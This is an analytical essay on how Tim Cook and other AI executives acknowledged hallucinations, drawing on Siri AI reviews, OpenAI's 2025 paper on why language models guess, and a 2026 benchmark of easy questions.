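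The same reviewer found that Siri AI several times mistook his girlfriend for his sister when he asked for group photos, and that some of its "facts" from the web came from sites he did not consider reputable. He judged it less likely to hallucinate than other chatbots when it drew on the user's own apps. This is plausible, but the confusion over his girlfriend shows that Siri AI could misread personal data too. He worried that he would one day blindly trust a wrong answer and suffer for it. This is more likely with an assistant that is usually right, because its users get out of the habit of checking its answers.

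By November the complaints had shifted towards Siri AI failing to respond. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, called it a huge upgrade that was still flawed. Siri AI found her holiday dates in her email within seconds, then found a friend's message confirming a free airport transfer. But it sometimes fell silent after a question, or answered on her iPhone when she was speaking to her watch. She still preferred Google's own Gemini assistant, partly because it was better at telling which device she was addressing. Apple had licensed Google's models, but that did not fix problems in the software around them.

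These reviews suggest that Siri AI could do much of what Apple had shown in 2024 but still made errors that an ordinary user would notice. They don't establish how often it made them. Gizmodo's reviewer did not count his requests, and the testers used different versions on different phones, so their impressions cannot be compared with Walker's "two-thirds to 80%" to measure the improvement.

### Ternus and the next step

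When John Ternus became chief executive in September 2026, Cook stayed on as executive chair. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) summarizes a Wired interview in which Ternus said of Apple's position in AI, "I really like where we're at." He did not want to release "AI for AI's sake", and said that when Apple gets it right, people "won't have to think about whether it was AI" or ordinary software that helped them. Cook had told Brownlee much the same in 2024.

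Ternus was more cautious about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions for each step. He said Apple wants Siri AI to offer them, but not until it can be sure that users truly understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). The caution is sensible. If Siri AI mistakes a user's girlfriend for a sister while searching for photos, the user sees the wrong pictures and tries again. An agent that made the same mistake while sharing an album might send it to the wrong person before anyone noticed.

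His condition is hard to reconcile with his remark to Wired, because people who do not have to think about whether AI is at work have little reason to learn how it fails. To understand the risks, they would also need to know roughly how often the agent makes mistakes and which tasks it handles badly. Apple had not given customers that kind of information about its summaries or Siri.

According to Quintet (2026), in *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress*, Gurman reported in November that Ternus had held a private meeting about Apple's AI plans and was pushing the company to move faster. Chawake (2026) wrote the next day, in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, that an agentic Siri could arrive as early as 2027.

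## How other AI executives spoke about hallucinations

Apple's record since 2024 shows how Cook's forecast turned out, but whether he was candid depends partly on what the heads of other AI companies had already admitted. People had been asking them about hallucinations for more than a year before Apple announced any generative AI features.

### Pichai on Bard and AI Overviews

In April 2023, soon after Google released its chatbot Bard, Scott Pelley of the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company was getting a lot of hallucinations. Pichai said that it was, that this was "expected", and that no one in the field "has yet solved the hallucination problems", according to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023). When Pelley asked whether anyone could solve them, Pichai called it "a matter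 of intense debate" and said he thought there would be progress.

Pichai conceded more than Cook did fourteen months later. He accepted that his own product had the fault and left open whether it could be fixed. The admission was also convenient, since a fault that all models share reflects badly on no single company. CBS News gave an example. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, had asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and recommended five books. When the programme's staff checked a few days later, they found that none of the books existed.

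Manyika told Pelley that Bard predicted the most probable next words rather than looking up answers, which helps explain how it could give a plausible title for a book that didn't exist. Users could check its answers with a "Google it" button that led to ordinary search. Pichai described the release as an experiment.

Pichai returned to the subject in May 2024 on Decoder, The Verge's podcast. Google had just announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, and the host, Nilay Patel, brought up an error in Google's demonstration from the day before. The video showed someone trying to fix a film camera and highlighted advice to open the back and jiggle the mechanism, which would ruin the film. Pichai replied that several experts consulted by the team had reviewed the answer and thought it was okay. He suggested that the advice might suit someone who didn't value the pictures,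 then accepted that Google had to keep getting better at such things.

The camera example is a reason for caution about Cook's statement that Apple had done "everything that we know to do". Google could truthfully say it had taken a sensible precaution, but the bad advice still went into a promotional video.

Futurism's *CEO of Google Says It Has No Solution for Its AI* (2024) quotes Pichai as calling hallucinations an "inherent feature" of language models and "still an unsolved problem". Futurism and 80 Level's *Google's CEO Doesn't Know When Its AI Will Stop Hallucinating* both quote his reason, that the same trait is "what makes these models very creative" and lets them write a poem immediately. He has a point, since a program that could only repeat sentences from its training text would never make up a book title but would never write a new poem either. But that creativity is of little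 use to people who ask a search engine factual questions. AI Overviews told one user to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese in place, and another that 13 American presidents had graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

The Verge published the interview just before complaints about these answers became widespread, so Pichai was not yet responding to a scandal. He said that Google's "metrics on factuality" had improved year on year. If so, the error rate can fall even if the problem is "inherent", and Google had figures that he could have given. He warned that AI Overviews would still sometimes get things wrong, but thought that people should not underestimate their usefulness because of this.

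### Forecasts of improvement

Sam Altman gave a more specific timeline. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, a professor named Bagler told him that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but became a serious problem in a recipe. Altman answered that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years" (Fortune, 2023), or by June 2025 at the latest.

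Altman did not say how to measure "better", so his forecast is hard to grade. OpenAI's later results are mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model gave wrong answers 75 percent of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26 percent of the time. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives hallucination rates of 49 and 52 percent on the same test for two other versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025. SimpleQA is difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday uses of ChatGPT, such as asking for a recipe. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. Altman was probably right that hallucinations would decrease, but they remained a problem.

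In April 2024, two months before Cook's interview, a former Google researcher made the bolder prediction that hallucinations would be "solvable" within a year, according to the headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). More than a year later, in September 2025, OpenAI still described them as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The prediction could still have been correct if "solvable" meant only that a remedy would exist, since companies might not have adopted it yet.

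Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a looser prediction in *Agents of action*, an essay about what 2025 would bring. He wrote that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" and would start to do things on people's behalf. The accuracy forecast was safe because AI improves every year, and Suleyman gave no figure to compare it with. The prediction that AI would act for people was easier to check. In December 2025 an interviewer for Bloomberg (2025) asked him about Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that carries out tasks such as shopping by typing and clicking in a browser. Suleyman said that it was magical when it worked but "doesn't always get it right", and that Microsoft was still experimenting and had not made it generally available.

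Suleyman's admission that the feature made mistakes is as vague as Cook's answer about how often errors happen, but Suleyman connected it to a decision not to give most people the feature yet. Cook was talking about features that Apple was about to offer to the public in beta.

The table compares these statements with Cook's on the same points.

| Speaker and date | Admits errors remain | Explains them | Rate, or date for improvement | Sees an upside | Help or safeguard for users |
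|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, April 2023 | Yes, in all models | No, though Manyika described next-word prediction | None | No | Button for checking with search |
| Altman, June 2023 | By implication | No | Large improvement in 18 to 24 months | No | None |
| Pichai, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, as inherent | None | Yes, creativity | Search results around the answer |
| Cook, June 2024 | Yes | No | None | No | None |
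| Suleyman, on 2025 | By implication | No | "More accurate" in 2025 | No | None |
| Suleyman, December 2025 | Yes, in one feature | No | None | No | Limited release |

Cook's row contains the least information, which makes him a less useful source. But it also means he made no dated promise that later failed and did not present errors as a benefit.

### Why language models guess

Pichai described hallucinations as "inherent," which suggests they are unavoidable. If they were, an executive would lose nothing by admitting to them. OpenAI's September 2025 paper reaches a different conclusion by considering the two stages of a model's training separately.

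In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The researchers compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. They set up an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and they prove that

*err* ≥ 2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ

where *err* is the share of the model's own output that is false and *e* is the share of test statements that it would misjudge. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ is a measure of how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. The last two terms are usually small. A model that often fails to tell true statements from false ones on some subject will therefore also write false ones.

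Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

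The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to say "I don't know", but the researchers argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer, since even a random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who want a high score have a reason to build models that guess.

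The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it does better to decline. At 80 percent confidence it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

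The SimpleQA results show how much the scoring matters. O4-mini was right on 24 percent of the questions and declined only 1 percent, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 percent and declined 52 percent. O4-mini is two percentage points ahead on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each error, it would score −201 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and both might have declined more often if they had been.

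In a paper, OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. As proof, the paper describes a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use as an assistant. GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided many errors by leaving more than half the questions unanswered, which customers might not accept. A model must also recognize when it is unsure. Letting it search for the answer does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

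In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, the mathematician Atsushi Suzuki accepts that hallucinations are inevitable, which OpenAI denies, but he doesn't think this explains the trouble people have with real systems. On either view, saying that some errors will always happen is a poor excuse for any particular error rate, because the rate depends on how a company trains its model and when it lets the model decline to answer.

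Apple could easily have designed its summary feature to decline when the model had low confidence in how to shorten an alert. The iPhone could have shown the sender's original text instead, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer leaves its user with nothing. Detecting the doubtful cases would have been harder. OpenAI's scoring example assumes that a model can usefully estimate its own confidence, but a small model that misreads a message may still assign high confidence to its summary.

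### Easy questions in 2026

AI models had made great advances in mathematics by November 2026, but they still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, to check whether a model that solved one would also solve the others.

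On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they were capable but inconsistent. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Relying on an assistant every day is more like the repeated test than the single try.

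These percentages probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. A confident miscount of mugs misleads the user in the same way as an invented book, although it is a different fault.

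Cook's concession of "not 100 percent" was true of Apple's small on-device model in 2024, and the results show that it was still true of the best models in the world two and a half years later.

### Candid or merely obvious

In Cook's favor, he admitted that Apple's product might make things up while he was launching it, before any customer had found an error. Neither the keynote nor the press release had mentioned the possibility. He could have talked about safeguards and left the question unanswered, but he conceded the point in the first and last sentences of his answer. He didn't predict that the problem would soon be solved, although such forecasts were circulating. Nor did he point out that every competitor had the same problem, as Pichai had done on national television.

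The case against Cook is that he had no better answer. Tyrangiel had asked him directly about hallucinations. If Cook had claimed full confidence, the first false summary would have proved him wrong, and buyers who later sued Apple for overselling Siri could have cited the claim. Evasion would have looked bad less than a month after Pichai had called the problem unsolved. Admitting to less than 100 percent confidence was the safest course, and Cook took it without giving a number, although Apple had already had people grade its summaries.

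Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only on how much credit Cook deserves. An admission is good evidence of candour when a less candid person would have avoided it. By June 2024 almost any executive would have made this admission, even one with a much worse product than Apple's, so Cook deserves little credit for it. He deserves somewhat more for his restraint about the future, because Altman had shown that an executive could offer a date and be well received.

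Cook could have made a more damaging admission. Apple's researchers had written in their June post that the summaries occasionally dropped important nuance. If he had repeated that to the Post, he would have named a specific feature and its fault, and readers would have known to open the original message when the details mattered.
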